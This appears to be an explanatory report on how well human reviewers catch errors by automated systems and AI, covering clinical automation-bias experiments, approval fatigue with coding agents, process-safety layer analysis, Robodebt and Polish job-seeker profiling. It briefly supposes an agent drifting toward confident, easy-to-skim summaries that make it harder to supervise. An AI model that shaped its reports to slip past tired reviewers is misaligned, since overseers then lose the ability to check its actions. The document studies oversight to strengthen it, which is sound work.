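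| Participants | Measure | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | Not tested | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | Not tested | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly | Not tested | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians choosing antidepressants | Mean score, 0 to 1 | 0.357 | 0.384 | 0.299 |

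At the radiologists' rates, an inexperienced reader would rate about 25 of the 40 later mammograms correctly. The advice was right for 28, so she would have done better to copy every suggestion. But every mammogram came with advice, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by wrong advice from the help given by right advice. Sánchez points out that the advice was wrong far more often than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

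The antidepressant experiment does have a baseline, and its effects are much smaller. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores by 0.058, and right advice raised them by 0.027, though that gain could be due to chance. There were two right recommendations for every wrong one, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and clinicians scored 0.356 with advice and 0.357 without. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable system, its advice would do more good than harm as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 32% of cases. But they would probably trust such a system more and check it less.

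Distrust did not help either. Someone who rejects nearly every recommendation is not validating them, any more than someone who accepts them all. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, but greater familiarity was associated with slightly lower accuracy and greater confidence.

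Explanations can even worsen performance. When Jacobs and colleagues explained a wrong recommendation with a short list of features from the patient's history, the mean score fell to 0.262. Only this type of explanation produced a score reliably below the baseline.

Sánchez's review adds newer experiments that fill some of the gaps. In one eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The harm in this case came from the absence of a prompt. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers on the same cases.

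In a second experiment, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI could consult a language model on six cases. Despite this training, those who received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

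### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, conducted a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences between average scores in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

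| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows are the most useful for designing a check. In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When the task was to classify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Bainbridge's operators had to check a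 controller that outperformed them, so they were in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews.

More recent AI has not removed the problem. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on overseeing AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies and found a loss of 0.35 compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. AI agents searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. The estimate uses only 171 comparisons because few experiments had also tested the AI alone.

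In a trial that Sánchez describes, fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some with the language model GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Human checks can still be useful despite these results. The meta-analyses measure average performance, while a safety check exists mainly to catch rare and serious errors. A person who introduces three small mistakes but stops one fatal dose has served the purpose of the check, even though average performance falls. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Experiments in which people and AI divided the work showed better results in the 2026 analysis, although this is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways.

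### Approval fatigue

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, make the checker's job harder because they ask for permission so often. A programmer using one may get dozens of requests a day to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

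*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why this might happen and get worse, an argument it summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and results faster than she can read them. Because nearly every request is routine, she falls back on quick judgements, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and people do not easily switch back to careful reasoning when an unusual request arrives. Over months, her skill at the work also fades, much as Bainbridge described in plant operators.

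If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This feedback loop would make the agent harder to supervise, even if nobody intended it.

The position paper contains no new measurements. It relies on earlier research into automation, studies of people using AI, and developers' accounts of their own work. The evidence for lapses of attention is reasonably strong. There is less evidence that supervising agents erodes skill, and the feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis that its proponents do not test.

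Anthropic has measured how people respond to approval requests, though it has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most permission requests in its programming agent with an automated check. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

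Programmers whose own files are at risk might catch more dangerous commands than the testers, who were working on somebody else's code in a test environment and so had less to lose. But fatigue alone can't explain a catch rate of 17% early in the session, when the testers had seen few requests. Many apparently never started checking. The testers also added little to the automated check, stopping six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

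Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users of the agent approve 97% of permission requests, perhaps by reflex or perhaps because most commands are safe. In sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

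Some users abandon the check altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission requests switched off.

### The Swedish screening trial

The most important counterexample, like the 2023 experiment, comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

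Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and their reading workload was 44% lower. They detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard group. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

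The same kind of help greatly reduced readers' accuracy in Dratsch's experiment and improved it in Sweden, partly because the error rates differed. The experiment included wrong advice for 30% of the later mammograms to study its effect, while the Swedish trial used a real product on ordinary patients, most of whom had no cancer to miss. Radiologists in the trial may have been just as easy to mislead, but they had far fewer occasions to be misled.

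The software's output was also easier to check. A radiologist can examine a marked spot on an image for herself, but a suggested BI-RADS category gives her a conclusion. Sánchez proposes that this explains why AI has helped in bounded detection tasks and not in open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. The explanation also fits a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, in which software that marked possible growths in real time raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. No trial has compared marks with conclusions directly, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

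The software in Sweden assigned a second radiologist to the examinations most likely to need one, instead of having two radiologists approve a machine's verdict on every examination. The trial compared the whole arrangement with standard practice, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the risk score, the marks or the second radiologist.

The eye-tracking study raises a worry about this design. If readers relax when the software marks nothing, they will miss some cancers that the software also missed, and a rise in total detection could hide those misses. Many of these cancers should show up as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could be chance, but the lack of a clear rise is reassuring.

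### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explanations and training are easy to add, but the evidence that they help is mixed at best. Explanations made no difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis, although they were associated with better human performance in the 2026 one. Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making readers feel accountable, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. His experiment tested none of these, and displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis.

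A reviewer who records her own answer before seeing the machine's cannot anchor on it, and the record later shows whether she changed her mind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice, and the logic is sound, but neither of the two clinical experiments tested it. The reviewer may also abandon a correct answer once she sees the machine's. Answering first takes as long as doing the work unaided, so it makes sense mainly for infrequent, serious decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, which could tempt an organisation to drop the practice.

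The Swedish trial supports having two people review high-risk cases, which was one part of a successful package. The second reader has to work independently. If she sees her colleague's opinion or the same misleading prompt before she examines the case, she is likely to make the same mistake, and her signature will make the decision look better checked than it was.

**Planted test cases.** An organisation can insert known errors among the decisions its reviewers check and count how many they catch. Anthropic found a catch rate of 13.6% this way, which no approval log would have revealed. The method works better for a department than for one person, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted errors. A planted dose or payment must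 never reach a real patient or account. Planting errors may improve reviewers' attention, as seeing an aid fail did in the experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, but whether that effect lasts through months of routine work is unknown.

An agent can ask for approval less often and for larger decisions, such as a whole plan. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with a plan, though they may reject it because they want a different feature rather than because they spotted a danger. Testers' rejection rate for dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5% during a session, which is a better argument for fewer requests. But fewer requests alone would at best restore the early rate, at which testers still approved five out of six dangerous commands. The remaining requests also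 have to show what a person needs to judge them, namely the command in its context, the files it will affect and whether anyone can undo it. An automated check can handle routine cases first, provided that it does not filter out the ones a person most needs to see.

**Rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shorter shifts and moving people between assisted and unassisted work. The decline over a session and Bainbridge's point about how soon a monitor's attention lapses are both reasons to try this. But the decline does not show that a break would reverse it, and a fresh reviewer needs time to learn what is going on. An experiment could settle the question fairly easily by randomly giving some reviewers a break after 50 requests, planting the same dangerous command in everyone's next few requests, and comparing how many reviewers in each group refuse it.

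## How much protection a human check adds

An organisation that calls a reviewer a safety net is claiming that fewer errors get through with her than without her, and it can put a number on that claim. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which reduced the danger by a factor of 1/0.864, or about 1.16. Chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots usually claim a factor of ten for an operator who responds to an alarm, and they have rules for when they may claim it.

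### Layers of protection

Engineers in these industries use a method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something will start to go wrong, multiply that by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed, and compare the result with a target. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) applies the method to fuel tank overflows like the one that caused the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot in England.

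In one of the group's examples, a worker does a task once a week and gets it wrong 1% of the time, which makes 0.52 errors a year. Suppose each error overfills a tank, and the operator's response to the high-level alarm and an automatic shut-off each fail one time in ten. The tank then overflows 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0052 times a year, or about once in 190 years.

Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. The group therefore counts a safeguard as a layer only if it is independent of the initial error and of every other layer, works by itself, and can be audited. A layer must detect the danger, determine the response and carry it out in time. An alarm does not count as a layer if nobody has decided how to respond to it, or if the operator has no way to stop the flow.

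A human check can easily lose its independence from the mistake it is meant to catch. If the worker who overfilled the tank is also the person who should answer the alarm, the group's simplest rule gives no credit for the response. Whatever caused the first mistake, such as tiredness or a wrong instruction, may still affect them when the alarm sounds. Without that credit, the estimate becomes one overflow every 19 years.

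Bringing in a colleague may not restore the credit. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, exclude everyone in the same workgroup, including supervisors, and usually exclude maintenance staff too, because people who work together soon come to trust one another. They allow the same person to count again if enough time or distance separates the two actions, or if the alarm keeps repeating while there is still time to act.

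The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, also looks at what the operator shares with the rest of the plant. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, explains that HSE gives no credit for an operator's check as protection if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor, operates a valve that belongs to another layer of protection, or has other demands on their time. A reviewer with a queue of other cases would get no credit because of those other demands.

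When one person checks another's work, the Process Safety Leadership Group asks what the checker can see that the first person could not. If an operator opens the wrong valve and tells the checker to look at that one, she will confirm that it is open and miss the mistake. If he forgets the valve, the check may never happen, because finishing the step is what prompts it. He may also take less care because he expects her to catch his mistakes. A reviewer who reads only a machine's summary of a case is in much the same position as the checker who looks only at the valve the operator points out.

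### Credit for answering an alarm

The tenfold figure is a threshold rather than a maximum. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten as a "low integrity" function. A plant can claim a larger reduction, but then the whole arrangement, including the operator, has to meet BS EN 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industries. If the alarm comes through the ordinary control system, the Process Safety Leadership Group allows a factor of ten at most.

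In its guidance on control systems, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. It accepts that a plant may achieve one in a hundred if it has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps monitoring them.

Equipment failures make a hundredfold reduction harder still. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that the hardware in its examples, from sensor to valve, has a failure probability of 0.045 with ordinary control equipment and 0.024 with safety-rated equipment. A tenfold credit with the ordinary equipment allows the operator to fail about 5.8% of the time. Even with the safety-rated equipment, a perfect operator could achieve at most a 42-fold reduction.

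Bridges and Clark expect operators to fail about 5% of the time when a plant has optimised every human factor, and they round this up to 10%. The failure rate depends heavily on how long the operator has to respond. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, cite estimates that staff in a nuclear control room have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and a 99% chance within 40. Nuclear control rooms always have several operators, unlike many chemical plants. Bridges and colleagues want operators to have more than 5 minutes to respond from the control room and more than 10 to respond out in the plant. By that standard, a driver with ten seconds to take over would not count as a layer of protection.

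Working conditions can also eliminate the credit. In the consultants' formula, an operator who practises a response once a year in otherwise ideal conditions fails about 2.2% of the time. Slight fatigue doubles this to 4.4%. If the response also needs coordination and the site has no rules for spoken communication, the figure triples to 13%, and the plant can claim no credit. The consultants describe both conditions as normal in the process industry. The percentages are less exact than they look because they come partly from the firm's own data, but a plant that hasn't checked its shift patterns can't know whether it qualifies for the factor of ten.

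### When person and machine miss the same errors

Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer misses 5% of errors. In 100,000 decisions, the machine makes 100 errors, and 5 remain after review if the reviewer's misses are independent of the machine's errors. But the blurred image or misleading record that caused the machine's error may also cause the reviewer to miss it. Dependence is how much more likely the reviewer is to err on cases the machine got wrong.

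Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human reliability in US nuclear plants contains formulas for this, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out and examine. If *p* is the probability that a person fails when nothing links her action to an earlier one, her probability of failing after an earlier failure is

- (1 + 19*p*)/20 with low dependence,
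- (1 + 6*p*)/7 with moderate dependence,
- (1 + *p*)/2 with high dependence.

With complete dependence it is 1. Put another way, low dependence removes a twentieth of her catches, moderate dependence a seventh and high dependence half. With *p* = 0.05, the results are:

| Dependence | Machine errors she misses | Errors left per 100,000 decisions | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5 | 20 |
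| Low | 9.75% | 9.75 | 10.3 |
| Moderate | 18.6% | 18.6 | 5.4 |
| High | 52.5% | 52.5 | 1.9 |
| Complete | 100% | 100 | 1 |

Improving the reviewer helps little when dependence is high. Even if she never missed an error under independent conditions, 50 of the 100 errors would remain. Giving her evidence that the machine did not use would help far more.

The weights in these formulas have no documented basis. According to Yang and Park, the handbook itself recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have applied them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimate dependence from experiments instead. If *w* people fail a first action and *m* of those also fail the second, the degree of dependence is

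(*m*/*w* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

They used this on student operators starting up a simulated nuclear plant. For one pair of actions, five students failed the first and one of them also failed the second, which gives a dependence of about 20%. Two other pairs had 100% dependence. These counts are too small for a reliable estimate, so with one failure in five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 72%. All eight pairs the paper lists include at least one double failure, so the list probably overstates how strong dependence usually is.

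The handbook and the students' data both concern one human action after another, so their findings may not apply to a human reviewing a machine's work. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate for that combination. Testers caught only 5.2% (6 of 116) of the commands that the automated check let through, about 62% below their overall catch rate and slightly worse than the handbook's high dependence. With only six catches, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 20% to 86%, but complete independence looks unlikely.

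### Errors that the reviewer adds

A reviewer can also overrule the machine's correct decisions. If she overrules 0.2% of them, she adds 0.002 × 99,900, or about 200, errors per 100,000 decisions, twice as many as the machine makes by itself. Even if her misses are fully independent, the total rises from 100 errors without her to 205 with her.

The check may still be worth having if a missed machine error does more harm than a wrong override. The checker removes 95 machine errors and adds 200 of her own, so the check does more good than harm only if a missed machine error is at least 2.1 times as harmful as a wrong override. With high dependence she removes only 47.5, and the ratio has to be at least 4.2. If engineers improve the machine to one error in 10,000 and her own rates stay the same with no dependence, the ratio has to be at least 21. A check that made sense when an organisation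 introduced it can therefore become harmful as the machine improves.

Shutting down a chemical plant unnecessarily carries a risk because the plant then has to start up again, and Bridges and Clark report that about half of major accidents in chemical-related industries happen during start-up. Bridges and colleagues value operators partly because they can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. The standard credit for an alarm response concerns only failures to act, so it includes neither the risk from needless shutdowns nor the benefit of operators preventing them.

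### Measuring the real figures

*LOPA: Friend or Foe*, a paper for chemical engineers, warns that layer of protection analysis can create a false sense of security. The warning is worth taking seriously partly because the human failure rate is often an assumption. An organisation that wants to use its own figures needs to measure at least how many errors its reviewers miss, how many correct decisions they overrule, and how much harder it is for them to spot the machine's errors than other errors.

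An organisation can estimate a team's miss rate by planting errors, but it needs many of them. To show with 95% confidence that the team misses no more than 10% of errors, it has to plant 29 and see the team catch every one. For a limit of 5%, it needs 59. Some of the planted errors should be mistakes the machine has actually made. If reviewers catch 95% of invented errors but only half of the machine's own, their misses are not independent of the machine's mistakes.

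Drills serve the same purpose for alarm responses. Bridges and colleagues describe a simple drill in which a supervisor hands a randomly chosen operator an index card with an alarm written on it and times the response. Three companies ran 98 such drills on 12 alarms. Operators took 2.2 to 7 minutes on average, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed.

If the drills were all comparable, the absence of failures makes a failure rate above about 3% unlikely. But each alarm had only 5 to 12 drills, and five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Drills without failures also cannot show which operators or alarms are weaker, so they do not support the sites' belief that equal success in every response would let them test just a sample of operators and alarms. The card also told the operator that there was an alarm, so the drills did not test whether she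 would have noticed it. A simulator that raises the alarm unannounced, during other work, would be a better test.

Full testing would take little of an operator's time. Bridges and Clark calculate that a site with 20 operators and 130 alarms would need 2,600 drills a year to test every operator on every alarm once. At 10 minutes each, the drills would take about 22 hours per operator, or 1% of working time. One US nuclear plant spends 60 hours per operator per year on demonstrating responses to critical alarms.

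Wrong overrides require a different method, because they happen on decisions that the machine got right. The organisation has to compare its override log with what later proved correct. In the example with independent misses, the log would contain 295 overrides, of which 200 were wrong. The reviewer wrongly overrules only one correct decision in 500, but these mistakes add up because there are 999 correct decisions for every error. A manager might wrongly conclude from the log that she is incompetent.

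Auditing the decisions she accepted would reveal much less about her misses, because only 5 of those 99,705 decisions would be wrong, and a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. Some outcomes also never become known. After an operator shuts down a plant, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had kept running, so other experts have to judge the case on the information the operator had at the time.

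Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept. A sudden rise in acceptance is a good reason to plant more errors, but it doesn't by itself show that people have become careless, because the machine may have improved.

A measured rate applies only to the workload at which it was measured. HSE wants plants to monitor how fast alarms arrive, how long operators take to respond, how busy they are and how many alarms stay active or keep repeating. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) uses "critical alarms per operator hour" as a measure. A site can derive an upper limit on the alarm rate from its own drills. If a response takes six minutes, ten alarms an hour would occupy an operator completely, and the operator would start missing deadlines well before that because alarms tend to bunch together.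 Once the alarm rate exceeds what the drills covered, the plant should stop claiming credit for the human check.

### The accidents that people prevent

Hollnagel and Dekker object to treating people as components with a failure rate. They draw on resilience engineering, a field that studies how people keep systems working under conditions the designers did not expect. They argue that safety experts overlook this work because the experts traditionally learn from failures rather than successes.

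In the worked example, if each of the 5 errors that the reviewer missed caused an accident, the accident file would contain those 5 and none of the 95 that she caught. An investigator would therefore find a human failure in every case.

That is a strong argument against judging people by accident counts, but it does not weaken the calculation, which starts with all 100 machine errors and counts the 95 that the reviewer catches. In practice, those catches are hard to record. Near-miss reports capture some of them, and Bridges and Clark recommend at least 15 such reports for every accident, a ratio they say few companies approach.

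The objection is stronger when something happens that nobody had listed. On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments damaged wiring, hydraulics and fuel tanks, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the fault messages and their procedures. The landing-distance software at first gave no result. The crew removed the wet-runway settings because the runway was dry, and the software then calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. They landed safely nearly two hours after take-off.

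Layer of protection analysis would give a crew no credit for diagnosing a novel fault. Bridges and colleagues state that a response cannot count as a layer if it requires such a diagnosis. Giving no credit is sensible in a safety calculation, since nobody can rehearse the response to an unknown failure, but it underestimates what the Qantas crew contributed.

One rescue cannot provide a better estimate, because people remember Qantas 32 for ending well, which makes it as selective a record as an accident file. The Air France crew in 2009 lost an aircraft that was much less damaged. To find out how often crews prevent disasters, researchers would have to collect serious unforeseen failures with both good and bad endings. Adaptability also has preconditions, as Hollnagel and Dekker's own example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes shows. The pilots had little chance against software they had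 not been told about.

The calculation and the objection largely concern different jobs. Planted errors and override logs measure how well people validate routine decisions, where a reviewer who departs from the machine's answer may well be wrong. Qantas 32 required exception handling, and the crew's freedom to depart from the machine's answer helped them. An airline can keep pilots on board for emergencies such as an engine burst without asking them to approve every autopilot correction, as long as they get enough practice to be useful in those emergencies.

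## Reviewing automated decisions on legal and ethical grounds

An organisation can count a reviewer's mistakes only if it knows the right answer to each case. In public administration, that answer usually comes from a rule, such as a formula for calculating a benefit, and the rule may be unlawful or unfair. A reviewer who applies a bad rule perfectly will have a measured error rate of zero even though she is approving wrong decisions.

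### Three questions about one debt

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the 13 fortnights of the second half. She correctly reports no earnings in those fortnights. In this simplified system, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. She receives 13 × $500 = $6,500 and is entitled to all of it.

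Later, a computer obtains her annual earnings from the tax office and spreads them evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each. On that basis her benefit should have been

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 a fortnight.

She therefore seems to have received $450 too much, 13 times over. The system demands $5,850 and adds a 10% penalty, which makes $6,435.

The system applied its rule correctly, because the tax figure is accurate and the arithmetic is right. But the rule is unlawful if the law bases the benefit on what the woman actually earned in each fortnight. Whether the rule is fair depends on matters such as who has to prove what, how difficult the proof is and which people the rule harms most. A lawful rule can still be unfair. If parliament retrospectively changed the law to allow averaging, the woman would still have to repay help that she had needed.

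A reviewer can answer the first question from the file. To answer the second, she needs the statute and probably a lawyer. The third requires facts about many other people, such as how many still have their old payslips. She could read a hundred files like this one and mark every debt correct without answering the second or third question.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government raised debts in much this way under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the report's overview.

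The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. It used to select about 20,000 files a year with the clearest signs of overpayment. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, a compliance officer handled each one. The officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Guidelines allowed officers to average annual earnings only if they still had no fortnightly figures.

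Robodebt made income averaging the default instead of a last resort. The department planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments and expected the whole budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years. It sent recipients their employer's figure for their annual income and required them to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the figure, the system averaged it. Nobody warned recipients that confirming a correct annual total could create a debt.

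After the full online launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files officers used to review in a year. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. In pilots only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (AIhub, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission report's finding that debts based on incorrect data went out "with no review".

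Staff still worked on the scheme. Compliance officers had instructions to direct people to the website, and the department later hired many temporary workers to handle enquiries. In a manual version run in 2015, staff had relied on the same tax data when a recipient did not respond. Having a person handle each case again would not have been enough if that person had to follow the same rule.

Several lawyers and officials did question the rule. The table shows what happened to their doubts, according to the Royal Commission. It mentions the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy.

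| When | Who doubted the rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at Social Services | A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the law would have to change. The later cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said no change was needed. |
| 2017 | The Ombudsman | Social Services produced a new in-house opinion that supported averaging. The Ombudsman's report did not question its legality. |
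| By mid-2018 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Human Services corrected the individual debts and went on averaging. |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | The departments never had its draft advice finalised and did not act on it. |
| March 2019 | Government Solicitor's lawyers | Human Services recalculated the claimant's debt, hoping to end her court case, and asked for further advice. |
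| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government settled the next case and in November stopped raising debts on averaged tax data alone. |

Some tribunal members saw that averaging could not prove a debt, even though they reviewed one case at a time. A lawyer can detect an unlawful rule in a single file by asking what evidence supports the decision. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and other claimants could not easily use the tribunal's first-tier decisions because it did not publish them. The department could have appealed and obtained a ruling with wider effect. It should at least have referred the decisions to Social Services, which had a legal duty to take account of them.

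Carney (2018), a law professor and former tribunal member, argued that the agency still had to prove a debt, so a person's failure to disprove one did not establish that it existed. He reported that debt cases at the tribunal rose by 28.5% in the scheme's first full year, from 3,387 to 4,354. The appeals had a common cause, but a manager who looked only at the outcome of each one would have seen separate mistakes that had been corrected.

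The Ombudsman's check failed for a different reason. His judgement depended on that of the departments he was supposed to check. He had to rely on them for legal advice, and they at first withheld the 2014 opinion. Human Services also contributed heavily to the wording of his 2017 report, which ministers then cited as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Robodebt was also unfair in ways that a ruling on averaging would not have fixed. The department asked people to account for earnings up to five years old, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business. Notices went to old addresses, and many people first heard of a debt from a collector.

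The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

### Profiling job seekers in Poland

Polish advisers could change the computer's answer, unlike Robodebt's staff. The profiling system calculated a score from registration data and a computer-based interview. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, one question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 possible answers. The score put people into one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. In January 2018, 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which excluded people from most programmes.

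Advisers changed fewer than one profile in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. These reasons add to the poor training, unclear guidance and hostile managers that the EDPS found. The EDPS also points out that operators fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. An adviser who accepts a wrong profile runs much less risk, because she can say she followed the system.

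The override rate may understate the advisers' influence. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, advisers entered the job seekers' answers, and the ministry advised them to hide the list of options from job seekers. An adviser could therefore have influenced the result by choosing a different answer, without logging an override. But this would have helped only job seekers whose advisers were willing to do it.

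The scoring rules were in a ministerial regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal because parliament should have specified in a statute which data the system could use. The Tribunal ruled against the arrangement in 2018. No number of overrides could have fixed this defect, because it affected every profile, including those that an adviser would have considered accurate.

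Advisers also could not easily see the system's effect on groups. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, according to AlgorithmWatch. In any one case the profile could look reasonable, because the person might well face more obstacles than other applicants. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* concludes that profiling had become a routine procedure by the time the government abolished it in June 2019.

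### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether reviewers would correct a system they knew was unfair. The reviewers were human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, then played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay.

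The researchers trained models to predict who would perform well. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 91% to 85%. The "generic" models, which used both, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Each of the 1,411 professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from either a fair model or a generic one, or with no advice. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how the applicants they chose had performed.

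| Advice | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Women favoured | Germans favoured |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic model | Men favoured | Germans favoured |

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the model rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although copying the model would have earned most of them more money. The advice was still enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with advice as without it.

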